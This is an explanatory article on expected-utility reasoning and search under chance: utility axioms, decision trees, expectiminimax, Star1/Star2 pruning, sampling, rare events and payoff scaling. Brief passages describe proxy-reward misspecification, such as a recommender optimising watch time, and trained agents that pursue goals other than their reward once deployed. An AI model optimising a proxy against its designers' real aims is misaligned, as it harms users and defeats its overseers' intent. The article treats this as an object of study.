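# Expected-Utility Reasoning in AI Agents When the Utility Function Is Wrong

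## Expected utility and the wrong utility function: the basic terms

Expected-utility theory is a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. A decision-maker who follows it assigns a number to every possible outcome, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and takes the action with the highest weighted average. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, traces the idea from Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, through the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, to present-day AI research, which took its model of a rational agent largely from economics. The theory matters for AI safety because people have to supply the numbers, by writing them down or by training them into a system, and people make mistakes. The averaging doesn't correct these mistakes, so an agent can calculate everything correctly and still pick an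 action that its designer would have forbidden.

A gamble (economists also say "lottery") is a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities, which add up to 1. An outcome's utility is a number for how desirable it is. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

A delivery drone carrying a hot pizza has two routes to the customer. On the short, windy ridge route, the pizza arrives hot with probability 0.8 and is lost to a gust with probability 0.2. On the slow, sheltered valley route, it always arrives lukewarm. Suppose the drone's utility function assigns 10 to a hot pizza, 6 to a lukewarm one and 0 to a lost one. The ridge route then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and the valley route has 6, so an expected-utility maximiser takes the ridge route. It would do the same for any probability of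 a hot arrival above 0.6, where the two expected utilities are equal.

For the general case, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, writes the expected utility of an action $a$ as

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} Cr(s)\,U(s_a),$$

where $s$ runs over the ways the world might be, $s_a$ is the outcome of doing $a$ if the world is that way, $U$ is the utility function, and $Cr(s)$ is the agent's degree of belief in $s$. He uses degrees of belief because an agent seldom knows the objective chances.

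### What the axioms give, and what they leave open

Why take an average at all? One could instead judge each gamble by its worst outcome, or by its likeliest one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's answer begins with preferences between gambles and brings in numbers only at the end. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states their theorem for a finite set of outcomes. It needs four conditions on the agent's preferences:

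- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of A is high enough, and worse than B when the chance of C is high enough. No outcome is so terrible that the agent would give up everything else to avoid the faintest chance of it.
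- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the agent ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function on outcomes.

The proof constructs the utility function in a way that also shows how to measure utilities. *Rational Decisions*, a set of UC Berkeley lecture slides by Stuart Russell and Dawn Song, describes the method. The best possible outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. For any outcome in between, the agent chooses between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is the value of $p$ at which the agent is indifferent. For the drone, a lukewarm pizza has a utility of 0.6. The independence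 axiom then lets us replace each outcome in a complicated gamble with its matching best-or-worst gamble, which leaves a single overall probability of getting the best outcome. That probability equals the expected utility, and an agent that prefers the best outcome to the worst wants it as high as possible. If we accept the axioms, averaging utilities is therefore the right way to evaluate a gamble.

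The drone's original utilities of 10, 6 and 0 represent the same preferences as the measured utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0. Multiplying all utilities by one positive number and adding one constant (a positive affine transformation) does not change any choice between gambles, and the theorem determines the utility function only up to such a transformation. Squaring the 0-to-1 utilities would keep the order of the three outcomes but lower the utility of lukewarm pizza to 0.36, and the drone would then be willing to cross the ridge in much stronger wind.

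The theorem is only about preferences, so the agent does not have to do any of this arithmetic. UC Berkeley's example is a lookup table that plays perfect tic-tac-toe. The table contains no utilities or probabilities, but it still behaves as an expected-utility maximiser would.

The four axioms also don't determine what an agent should prefer. A drone that assigned a utility of 10 to a lost pizza and 0 to a hot one would satisfy all four. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) illustrates this with three pizza toppings, which can be ranked consistently in six orders. Consistency alone gives no reason to choose one order over another. The axioms therefore don't support the idea, which people sometimes imply, that a rational agent's goals must be sensible.

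The theorem also doesn't require an agent to be neutral about risk in money, because the agent maximises average utility, and utility need not rise in proportion to money. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its winnings in dollars, and it holds a lottery ticket that pays 10,000 dollars or nothing, each with probability one half. The ticket's average payout is 5,000 dollars, but its expected utility is half of 100, or 50, which is the utility of 2,500 dollars. The agent would therefore sell the ticket for anything above 2,500 dollars, and it satisfies the axioms just as well as an agent that holds out for 5,000.

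Naudé notes experiments in which people violate the axioms. In work on AI, the most criticized axiom is completeness. Developers commonly train AI systems on human comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that this procedure generally doesn't let the person answer "I cannot compare these", so the data look complete even where the person's preferences are not.

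### Trees and Markov decision processes

The drone made one choice and faced one chance event, but most agents face several of each in turn. A decision tree represents these as choice nodes, where the agent picks the next branch, and chance nodes, where the next branch is random with stated probabilities. Each path ends in a utility, called the terminal payoff. The pizza problem is a tree with one choice node (ridge or valley), one chance node on the ridge branch (gust or no gust) and terminal payoffs of 10, 0 and 6. The tree grows if the drone can respond to events. For example, a warning gust halfway up the ridge adds a choice node (press on or turn back), and the value of setting out over the ridge then depends on what the drone would do there. Algorithms for evaluating such trees start from the terminal payoffs and work backwards.

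Trees get big quickly. With ten possible continuations at every step, a tree six steps deep has a million end points. Many of those paths pass through the same situation, though, and a Markov decision process takes advantage of this. Naudé credits the approach to Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard, who developed it between 1957 and 1960. The model has five parts:

- states, such as the drone's position, its battery charge and whether it still has the pizza;
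- actions available in each state;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state from the present state and action alone, so that the earlier history drops out;
- a reward, which is a number that the agent collects at each step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later.

A rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation is a policy. An agent that collects rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ has a total of

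$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total. This is the same theory as before. Each total belongs to one complete path through the process, so one can unroll the process into a tree, add up the discounted rewards along each path and write the sum at the end of it as the terminal payoff. With rewards of 10, 6 and 0 over three deliveries and a discount factor of 0.9, the payoff at the end of that path is 10 + 5.4 + 0 = 15.4. Levine uses the more general form, in which the utility function assigns a number to the whole trajectory, and a utility that adds up over time is a special case. Some goals fit the special case badly. "Never visit the same street twice" cannot be a sum of rewards for being in particular streets, unless the state also keeps a record of the streets already visited.

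The discount factor is part of the utility function, and it also keeps the total finite when a process has no end. If no reward exceeds 10, a factor of 0.9 holds the total to 100 or less. The factor also affects what an agent chooses. Offered a reward of 10 now or 12 two steps later, an agent with a factor of 0.9 values the later reward at 9.72 and takes the 10, while an agent with a factor of 1 waits. A designer who wants a patient agent but sets the discount factor too low has written down the wrong utility function, even if every reward is right.

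### Wrong beliefs, wrong estimates, wrong goals

There is more than one way for the drone to fly over the ridge when it should have taken the valley.

The drone's probabilities may be wrong. Suppose the real chance of a hot arrival today is 0.5. The ridge then has an expected utility of 5 and the valley 6, but a drone whose weather model still gives 0.8 takes the ridge route. Levine describes a more dangerous case, in which a pizza drone with a harmless goal sets the pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address.

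Or the drone may have a utility function that is correctly stated but hard to evaluate. Suppose the operator wants outcomes scored by how satisfied the customer will be, and the utility function is defined that way. The drone can't observe satisfaction directly, so it has to estimate it, and it has scored a lukewarm pizza at 6. This customer reheats everything and would score it at 9, which makes the valley the better route. According to UC Berkeley, decision-makers usually have only estimates of the exact utilities. More customer ratings would reduce the drone's error.

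More ratings would do nothing for a drone with the wrong utility function. Suppose the ridge route passes low over a hospital, the operator minds waking the patients, and on the operator's own scale the noise takes 5 off any flight that way. The ridge is worth 8 − 5 = 3 to the operator, half as much as the valley. The drone's function counts only the customer's satisfaction. Give it perfect weather forecasts and perfect knowledge of the customer and it will still choose the ridge, because noise appears nowhere in the quantity it maximises. (An agent that treated its own utility function as a guess about what the operator wants would be in a better position, since complaints from the hospital would then count as evidence.)

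The drone does the same thing in all three stories, which makes diagnosis difficult. Levine points out that many combinations of an agent's goal and its model of the world fit the same behaviour, so we cannot infer both from behaviour alone without further assumptions.

The true utility is the utility function that expresses what the designer or user wants. The proxy utility, called proxy reward in the reinforcement-learning literature, is the one the agent maximises. The difference between them is harmless if one is a positive affine transformation of the other. A difference that can change which action ranks highest is a misspecification. Levine gives the example of a content recommender whose makers want it to benefit users but measure its success by the time users spend on the platform. This time is easy to count, but material that leaves people angry or misinformed can score well on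 it.

These definitions have two complications. First, if the designer's own preferences have gaps, as critics of completeness suspect, there is at best a family of true utility functions rather than a single one. Second, the proxy utility may differ from the reward the designer wrote, so even a correct reward can produce an agent with the wrong goal. Levine warns that an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise some reward often does not pursue that reward once it is in use, especially where conditions differ from those in training.

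### Must a capable system maximise expected utility?

One argument that advanced AI will fit this model is based on the risk of exploitation. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, claimed that any agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. Rivals have an incentive to find such weaknesses, he argued, and a self-improving system would have reason to remove them even before a rival appeared, so long as the repair did not take too many resources. The standard illustration is a cycle of preferences. In Yudkowsky's version, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He pays a penny to swap his mushroom slice for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, which leaves him with his original slice and a penny poorer. Philosophers call this a money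 pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets a stricter standard for such arguments, under which the victim must know in advance what decisions he faces and still pay for something he could have kept for free. If violating any of the axioms exposes an agent to a money pump, and capable systems do not let themselves be pumped, then capable systems will satisfy the axioms and, by the theorem, behave as if they maximise expected utility.

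The critics reply that an agent can avoid sure loss without satisfying the axioms. Bales observes that nobody has a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates it may pay a penny to escape an arbitrarily small chance of disaster, but that is not a guaranteed loss. He adds that immunity takes computation and design effort, and that company boards which vote by majority can have cyclic preferences and still survive in ruthless markets. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, challenges completeness. An agent that cannot rank A against B might swap A for B and then B for a slightly worse A, but it can protect itself with a policy of never taking anything it ranks strictly below an option it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices, that policy never makes it act against a preference. *Beyond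 Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes from this line of work that rational agents need not be representable as expected-utility maximisers. Bales, however, suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed as a prediction of how advanced systems would behave. He also thinks that pressure towards competence may bring systems somewhat closer to the expected-utility model, though he warns that one can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function, so calling a system a maximiser does not by itself help predict what it will do. Only experiments can show how closely today's language models fit the model. It is worth studying on either view, since reinforcement learning already scores agents against a numerical objective that someone has to choose.

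## Computing expected utility through a tree of choices and chances

The drone that can turn back illustrates working backwards through a decision tree. Suppose a warning gust hits it halfway up the ridge with probability 0.3. If it presses on after a warning, the pizza arrives hot with probability 0.45. Without a warning the probability is 0.95, which keeps the overall chance at 0.8. Turning back means a cold pizza, which has a utility of 5. At the choice node after a warning, pressing on has an expected utility of only 4.5, so the drone would turn back, and the node is worth 5. Without a warning, the rest of the flight is worth 9.5. The ridge route is therefore worth 0.7 × 9.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.15, slightly more than the 8 it was worth when the drone couldn't turn back.

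This procedure is expectimax: at the agent's own choices take the maximum, at chance nodes take the probability-weighted average. Some trees also contain an opponent who wants the agent's payoff to be as low as possible. At the opponent's choices the procedure takes the minimum, and its name becomes expectiminimax. Donald Michie published it in 1966. Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues (2013), in *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search*, write the rule as a recursive formula. With a separate line for chance nodes, the value of a node $n$ with children $c$ is

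$$V(n)=\begin{cases} U(n) & \text{if } n \text{ is an end point}\\ \max_{c} V(c) & \text{if the agent moves at } n\\ \min_{c} V(c) & \text{if the opponent moves at } n\\ \sum_{c} P(c)\,V(c) & \text{if } n \text{ is a chance node.}\end{cases}$$

As a program it takes a few lines:

```
value(n):
    if n is an end point:        return U(n)
    if the agent moves at n:     return max of value(c) over children c
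    if the opponent moves at n:  return min of value(c) over children c
    if n is a chance node:       return sum of P(c) * value(c) over children c
```

Danyluk (2017) works through a small tree in the lecture slides *Games*. The agent moves left or right, a fair coin is tossed, and then the opponent picks one of two end points. After a left move, the coin leaves the opponent with a choice between 2 and 4 or between 7 and 4. After a right move, the choice is between 6 and 0 or between 5 and −2. The opponent always takes the lower number, so the four minimum nodes are worth 2, 4, 0 and −2. Averaging over the coin gives (2 + 4)/2 = 3 for left and (0 − 2)/2 = −1 for right, so the agent goes left. Replacing the 7 with 7,000 would not change any value above it in the tree, because the opponent would still pick the 4.

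### Why the search has to stop early

If the agent has $b$ actions at each step and chance has $n$ outcomes, a tree that is $m$ steps deep has $(bn)^m$ end points. Klein and Abbeel's *Adversarial Search* uses the example of backgammon, where two dice can fall in 21 distinguishable ways and a player then has about 20 legal moves. That makes about 420 continuations after one turn, 176,400 after two, 74 million after three and 31 billion after four. Chess has no dice and about 35 moves per turn, so a turn of backgammon has more than ten times as many continuations as a turn of chess.

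The usual remedy is to stop at a fixed depth and put an estimate where the rest of the tree would have been. The estimate comes from an evaluation function, which scores an unfinished position by features such as the difference in material, or by a trained neural network. Many programs use iterative deepening: they search to depth one, then start again to depth two, and so on until time runs out, so that a decision is available whenever the clock stops. The recursion is the same as before, but it no longer guarantees the best move, since the numbers at the bottom are now guesses. (Taking maxima over guesses also favours the ones that happen to be too high, a problem that returns later.)

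Klein and Abbeel show how a search cutoff can make an agent fail even when its payoffs are all correct. Their Pacman looks two moves ahead and stands near the only dot in range. Eating the dot now adds as much to the score as eating it one move later, so the search rates the two plans equally and Pacman may step away. It then plans again, finds the same tie, and may step back, repeating this until it starves.

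Deeper search and better estimates can partly substitute for each other, and backgammon programs rely more on the estimates. Klein and Abbeel attribute the world-champion-level play of TD-Gammon, a program trained by reinforcement learning, to a very good evaluation function combined with a search only two levels deep. Hauk, Buro and Schaeffer, in *\*-Minimax Performance in Backgammon*, likewise found that good play with modern evaluation functions does not require deep searches.

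### Pruning and the need for bounds

A program can also save work by skipping branches that cannot affect the decision. In games without chance, the standard method is alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program has already found a move worth 4, and while examining another move it finds a reply that would leave it with only 3. The opponent could choose that reply, so the new move is worth at most 3, and the program can skip the other replies.

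At a chance node this reasoning fails. Nobody chooses the outcome, and a single bad outcome puts no ceiling on an average. Ballard (1983), in *The \*-Minimax Search Procedure for Trees Containing Chance Nodes*, saw that the ceiling comes back if we know the lowest and highest possible payoffs. In his example, payoffs lie between 0 and 10, and a chance node has four equally likely outcomes, of which the program has evaluated two, at 5 and 3. If both of the others turn out to be worth 0, the node is worth (5 + 3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2. If both are worth 10, it is worth 7. An agent that already has a move worth 7 or more can stop there. In general, if $S$ is the set of outcomes already evaluated and $q$ is the total probability of the rest, then

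$$\sum_{c\in S} P(c)V(c) + q\,v_{\min}\ \le\ V(n)\ \le\ \sum_{c\in S} P(c)V(c) + q\,v_{\max}.$$

Ballard's simplest algorithm, Star1, updates these limits after every outcome and stops once the node can no longer affect the choice of move. Star2 adds a look ahead for games in which the opponent moves after the dice. Any single reply puts an upper limit on an outcome's value, so Star2 first examines one reply to each outcome. If the four replies are worth 6, 3, 4 and 5, the chance node is worth at most 4.5. An agent that already has a move worth 5 can then drop the node without fully searching any of the four branches. On small artificial trees, Ballard found that Star1 reduced the work of an exhaustive search by 25 to 30 percent. Star2 reduced it by more than half with the moves in random order, and by a factor of about ten with the best moves first. Hauk and colleagues report that Star2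 let strong backgammon programs search every move to depth five under tournament conditions, up from depth three.

The pruning depends on $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$. If payoffs in Ballard's example could range from −1,000 to 1,000, the same two evaluated outcomes would show only that the node's value lies between −498 and 502, which rules out very little. Without known bounds, any unexamined outcome with positive probability could change the average by any amount, so the program has to visit every one. The bounds also have to be correct. If a designer declares 10 to be the highest payoff and some unexamined end point has a payoff of 50, Star1 can discard the best move in the tree.

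### Sampling instead of averaging

Sampling attacks the other factor in the cost, the number of chance outcomes. In sparse sampling, a program draws a fixed number $c$ of outcomes at each chance node, with the right probabilities, and takes their plain average as the value of the node. Lanctot and colleagues extended a known guarantee for this method to games with an opponent. If payoffs lie between $-v_{\max}$ and $v_{\max}$ and each position has $|A|$ actions, then the sampled value $\hat V_d$ of a depth-$d$ search satisfies

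$$\Pr\left(|\hat V_d - V_d|\le \lambda d\right)\ \ge\ 1-(2c|A|)^d\exp\left(-\frac{\lambda^2 c}{2v_{\max}^2}\right).$$

The number of possible positions does not appear in the formula, so the guarantee is as good for an enormous game as for a small one. But it requires a lot of computation. With payoffs between −1 and 1, ten actions and a depth of two, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.2 with 95 percent confidence takes more than 5,200 samples at every chance node, or about 2.7 billion end points in total. For a game with 21 possible dice rolls, going through all the rolls would be much quicker.

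Much smaller samples did well in practice. Lanctot and colleagues added sampling to expectimax, Star1 and Star2, and tuning on four games led them to use between 1 and 30 samples per chance node. At 200 milliseconds per move, the sampling versions beat the exact versions in every game, most clearly in the dice game Can't Stop, where Star2 with sampling won 85 percent of its games against Star2 without it. The researchers also solved another dice game, Pig, so that they could compare estimates with true values. Sampling made expectimax's estimates for Pig slightly worse (the mean squared error rose from 91.4 to 95.3) but its moves slightly better (the average loss against perfect play fell from 0.56 to 0.52).

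Monte Carlo tree search samples promising moves more often than others. It builds the tree through repeated simulations, each of which starts at the current position and moves down the existing tree. At a decision node, the simulation picks the move with the highest score, which is the move's average result so far plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried. At a chance node, it draws an outcome at random. When it leaves the existing tree, it adds a new node, then either plays the game out with quick, often random moves or takes an estimate from an evaluation function. It then adds the result to the running average of every node along the path. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), minimax values dominated game-playing research from 1950 to 2006, before this averaging of samples became popular. Stochastic AlphaZero, which *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026)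 uses, also alternates decision and chance nodes, but it draws outcomes from probabilities that a trained model predicts. If those probabilities are wrong, running more simulations will not correct the averages.

A running average can underestimate the value of a node where the agent chooses the move. If 80 simulations through the node tried a move worth 10 and 20 tried a move worth 0, the average is 8, although an agent that reaches the node can get 10. The error shrinks only as the simulations concentrate on the better move.

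One can also roll all the dice in advance, which turns a game of chance into an ordinary game with a much smaller tree. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2023), in *Learning to Play Stochastic Two-player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*, trained a program this way on EinStein würfelt nicht!, a dice race on a five-by-five board. But players who know the coming rolls can plan around them. For example, a bet that pays 10 for correctly calling a fair coin toss and nothing otherwise is worth 5. If the toss is fixed beforehand and the player knows the result, the bet is worth 10, because the player calls the side that will come up. In their experiments, training with pre-rolled dice gave good results, but a method that averaged over the dice gave better ones.

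### Unbounded Expectiminimax and the test on eight games

In the newer *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information Games*, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2027) combine random draws with exact averages. Their algorithm, Unbounded Expectiminimax, has no depth limit. On each pass it moves down from the current position, taking the highest-valued child at the agent's choices, the lowest-valued child at the opponent's, and a randomly drawn outcome at each chance node. When it reaches a position new to the tree, the evaluation function scores all of that position's children. The algorithm then recalculates every value on the way back up with the expectiminimax rule, using true maxima and minima and the game's own probabilities. Even an unlikely outcome therefore counts in the average from the start, at the value the evaluation function first gave it. The random draws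 only determine which outcomes the program examines further. The algorithm has no constant to tune, but it also gives no bonus to neglected moves, so a move whose first score is much too low can stay unexamined for the whole search.

The researchers tested two additions. With "completion", the program always plays a move it has proved to win, avoids moves it has proved to lose if it can, and (in the unbounded search) stops searching moves it has solved. With "safe decision", the program plays the move it favoured most often during the search, even if another has the highest value at the end. This gives some protection against errors in the evaluation function.

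They ran the algorithms on eight games: Azul, backgammon, Can't Stop, EinStein würfelt nicht!, Kingdomino, its larger variant Mighty Duel, Martian Dice and Shogun. They trained 30 evaluation functions for each game, spending ten days on each function. Every algorithm then played a classic Expectiminimax opponent with all 30 × 30 pairings of evaluation functions, once in each seat, for a total of 1,800 matches per game and 14,400 across all games. Each side had 10 seconds per action in the first round and 1 second in the second. A win counted 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The averages over all eight games are in percent, with 95 percent confidence intervals of at most about ±1.2 points.

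| Algorithm | 10 s per action | 1 s per action |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded Expectiminimax, completion | 6.77 | 1.51 |
| Unbounded Expectiminimax, safe decision and completion | 5.01 | 4.69 |
| Classic Expectiminimax, completion | −0.99 | −3.84 |
| Unbounded Expectiminimax, safe decision | −1.43 | 1.72 |
| Unbounded Expectiminimax | −2.70 | −3.81 |
| Classic Expectiminimax | −6.00 | −5.12 |
| Monte Carlo tree search with evaluation function, completion | −6.82 | −9.97 |
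| Monte Carlo tree search with evaluation function | −7.24 | −11.09 |
| The same, without evaluating chance nodes | −8.49 | −16.53 |
| The same, averaging over move sequences instead of positions | −19.30 | −24.47 |
| Monte Carlo tree search with playouts only | −55.73 | −70.22 |

The opponent in this table was classic Expectiminimax, but it evaluated positions in batches on its graphics processor, which made it about 6 percent stronger. The tested algorithms did not use batching, so a score of zero does not mean equal strength, and classic Expectiminimax itself scored −6. The fair comparison is between rows. At 10 seconds, the best unbounded search has a modest lead of almost 8 points over the best classic search. If there are no draws, a score of 6.77 means about 53 wins in 100 matches.

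The lead also varies from game to game. The scores at 10 seconds, with margins of at most 4 points, were as follows (every column except the last includes completion):

| Game | Unbounded | Unbounded, safe | Classic | Monte Carlo with evaluation | Monte Carlo, playouts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azul | 4 | 20 | −7 | 17 | −97 |
| Backgammon | 2 | −4 | −4 | −13 | −94 |
| Can't Stop | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −7 |
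| EinStein würfelt nicht! | −3 | −23 | 0 | −7 | −10 |
| Kingdomino | 19 | 25 | −3 | 1 | −23 |
| Mighty Duel | 9 | 10 | 2 | −1 | −78 |
| Martian Dice | −1 | −7 | 0 | −7 | −40 |
| Shogun | 19 | 18 | 0 | −48 | −97 |

Much of the unbounded search's advantage over the classic one comes from Kingdomino and Shogun. In Can't Stop, EinStein würfelt nicht! and Martian Dice, the two searches perform too similarly to tell apart. Safe decision gains 16 points in Azul but loses 20 in EinStein würfelt nicht!. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave still recommend safe decision as a default, and the averages at 1 second per action support that recommendation.

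The comparison was fair to Monte Carlo tree search in one respect, because the researchers tuned its bonus constant for every game. But the evaluation functions came from their own training system, Athénan, which learns from an expectiminimax-style search, and none of the Monte Carlo versions had a network to suggest promising moves, as AlphaZero does. The results therefore don't show how the new algorithm would perform against a full AlphaZero-type program. The numbers at the leaves mattered a great deal. Replacing playouts with a trained evaluation function raised Monte Carlo tree search's score by 48 points at 10 seconds, while switching from that version to the best algorithm in the study added 14.

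### Rare outcomes

An outcome with probability 0.001 is absent from 1,000 independent samples with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. The size of the resulting error depends on the outcome's utility. Suppose crossing a ridge has utility 8 unless the drone falls on a crowd, which happens once in a thousand flights and has utility −10,000. The true expected utility is 0.999 × 8 − 10, or about −2, so the drone should take the valley route, which has utility 6. A planner that draws 1,000 samples of the ridge crossing has a 37 percent chance of sampling no accident. It would then estimate the ridge's utility at exactly 8 and send the drone over it, even though its utility function and probabilities are both correct. If the accident had utility −8 instead, missing it would shift the estimate by only 0.016.

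The 1 to 30 samples that worked well for Lanctot and colleagues would miss such an accident at least 97 percent of the time. They were enough for board games, in which the dice have few faces and a single throw can lose no more than the game. Exact averaging over all outcomes, as in Unbounded Expectiminimax, gives the accident its correct weight of 0.001 but multiplies that weight by the evaluation function's first guess at the accident's value. If that guess is an ordinary 8, the error is the same as if the accident had been missed, until a random draw leads the search to it.

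It takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the accident even once, and far more to estimate its probability well. After $N$ simulations of an event with probability $\mu$, the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{N\mu}$. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error* (2022) calculates that estimating a one-in-a-million probability with a relative error of 1 percent takes ten billion simulations.

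The standard solution is importance sampling. The planner draws the rare event more often than it occurs and gives each draw a smaller weight to compensate, which keeps the estimate correct on average, as *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) explains. If the planner draws the drone's accident half the time, each accident gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each safe flight a weight of 1.998. With 1,000 samples, the typical error in the expected utility then falls from about 10 to less than 0.6. This works because we knew which event to draw more often. In a long sequence of decisions, a disaster may need several unlikely steps in a row, and the planner has to find out which ones. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents two algorithms that learn what to sample more often.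 On a control task, their estimates of the failure probability were more accurate than those of several existing methods.

None of these methods corrects a wrong probability in the model. If the model wrongly puts the chance of the accident at one in a million, better sampling will only bring the planner's estimate closer to the wrong average. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) presents a version of sparse sampling that plans for unfavourable transition probabilities as well as the expected ones. In two test domains with a wrong model, this version had substantially fewer catastrophic failures than ordinary sparse sampling.

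### Wrong assumptions about the other player

Probabilities are especially hard to determine when the uncertain event is another agent's choice. Klein and Abbeel use a tree with two moves, A and B. After A, the other player chooses between end points worth 10 and 10 to the agent. After B, the choice is between 9 and 100. If the agent models the other player as a minimum node, it expects to get 9 after B, so it plays A. If it uses a chance node with even odds, B is worth 54.5, so it plays B. Each choice is wrong if the other player is not as assumed. The agent loses 1 point by playing B against an opponent who minimizes its payoff, and an average of 44.5 points by playing A when the other player chooses at random.

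In this example, wrongly assuming that the other player is hostile loses more utility than wrongly assuming that it plays randomly, but that depends on the payoffs. If the end points after B were −100 and 130, their even average would be 15, still better than A's 10, but a hostile player would choose −100. An agent that isn't sure which kind of player it faces can treat its uncertainty as one more chance node. If the other player is hostile with probability $q$ and otherwise random, the original B is worth $9q + 54.5(1-q)$, which is more than 10 as long as $q$ is below about 98 percent. With −100 and 130, B is better only if $q$ is below about 4 percent.

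The other player might also be friendly. In their Stanford course notes, Charikar and Sadigh (2019) have the agent choose one of three bins, (−50, 50), (1, 3) or (−5, 15), and the other player then picks a number from it as the agent's payoff. The best bin depends on how the other player picks. It is (−50, 50) if the other player is helpful, (1, 3) if they are hostile, and (−5, 15), which averages 5, if they pick at random.

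Klein and Abbeel also report results from Pacman games in which a ghost either hunts Pacman or moves at random. They played five games with each combination.

| | Hunting ghost | Random ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman plans with minima | won 5 of 5, average score 483 | won 5 of 5, average score 493 |
| Pacman plans with averages | won 1 of 5, average score −303 | won 5 of 5, average score 503 |

Five games is a small sample, but the difference against the hunting ghost is large. Wrongly assuming a random ghost lowered Pacman's score by 786 points per game, compared with 10 for wrongly assuming a hunter. Planning with minima therefore seems like the safe default here, though the move with 9 and 100 shows how much an agent can lose by it in another setting. It also assumes that the other player's payoffs are the exact reverse of the agent's, and the agent can be wrong about that too.

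If the agent knows something about how the other player decides, it can assign more accurate probabilities at the chance node than equal ones. Klein and Abbeel imagine an opponent who plays the minimising move 80 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random. With two moves available, the minimising one then has probability 0.9, and B in the original tree is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 100 = 18.1, which is still more than A. Getting these probabilities requires simulating the opponent at every node, which soon becomes very slow, and slower still if the opponent is simulating the agent.

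## How the scale of terminal payoffs sets the decision

In Danyluk's tree the opponent moved last, and changing a payoff of 7 to 7,000 did not change the agent's choice. If a fair coin, rather than the opponent, had decided between the 7 and the 4, the same change would have raised the value of that branch from 5.5 to 3,502. An opponent's choice depends only on the order of the payoffs, but an average also depends on how far apart they are. The designer of an agent that plans under chance therefore has to get the distances between payoffs right as well as their order.

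### Order is enough for minimax but not for averages

An example from UC Berkeley illustrates this with two options, a wide one that leads to 0 or 40 and a narrow one that leads to 20 or 30. Squaring the payoffs gives 0, 1,600, 400 and 900, and their order stays the same because none of them is negative.

| | Wide option | Narrow option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chances, original payoffs | 20 | 25 | narrow |
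| Even chances, squared payoffs | 800 | 650 | wide |
| Opponent picks, original payoffs | 0 | 20 | narrow |
| Opponent picks, squared payoffs | 0 | 400 | narrow |

The minimax choice survives any change that keeps the payoffs in order. To see why, let $f$ be a strictly increasing function and replace every terminal payoff $u$ with $f(u)$. The larger of two numbers stays the larger, so

$$\max(f(a),f(b))=f(\max(a,b)),\qquad \min(f(a),f(b))=f(\min(a,b)).$$

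If we compute values upward from the end points, every node that had the value $V$ now has the value $f(V)$, and the move with the highest $V$ also has the highest $f(V)$.

At a chance node this works for positive affine transformations. If $f(u)=au+b$ with $a>0$, then

$$\sum_c P(c)\,\bigl(aV(c)+b\bigr)=a\sum_c P(c)\,V(c)+b,$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. Maxima and minima also pass the change upwards, so every choice in the tree stays the same, with or without an opponent.

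No other order-preserving change is safe in every tree. If $f$ is increasing but not affine on the payoffs, it alters the relative spacing of some three of them, $x<y<z$. Let $p=(y-x)/(z-x)$. A gamble that pays $z$ with probability $p$ and $x$ otherwise then averages exactly $y$, so an agent with the original payoffs is indifferent between the gamble and a certain $y$. After the change one of the two is better. Suppose it is the certain $y$. If we now raise $p$ very slightly, the agent with the original payoffs prefers the gamble and the agent with the changed payoffs still takes $y$. (If the gamble is better after the change, lowering $p$ slightly reverses the choice the other way.)

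A particular choice can still stay the same by luck. In the example above, taking square roots instead of squares would leave the narrow option ahead. Danyluk gives a case where the choice reverses, starting with payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A gamble that pays 2 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1 averages 2.1, while one that pays 1 and 4 with the same probabilities averages 1.3. Replacing the four payoffs with 1, 20, 30 and 400 changes the averages to 21 and 40.9. The 400 causes the reversal although it has only a 10 percent chance, and any payoff above 201 in its place would also reverse the choice.

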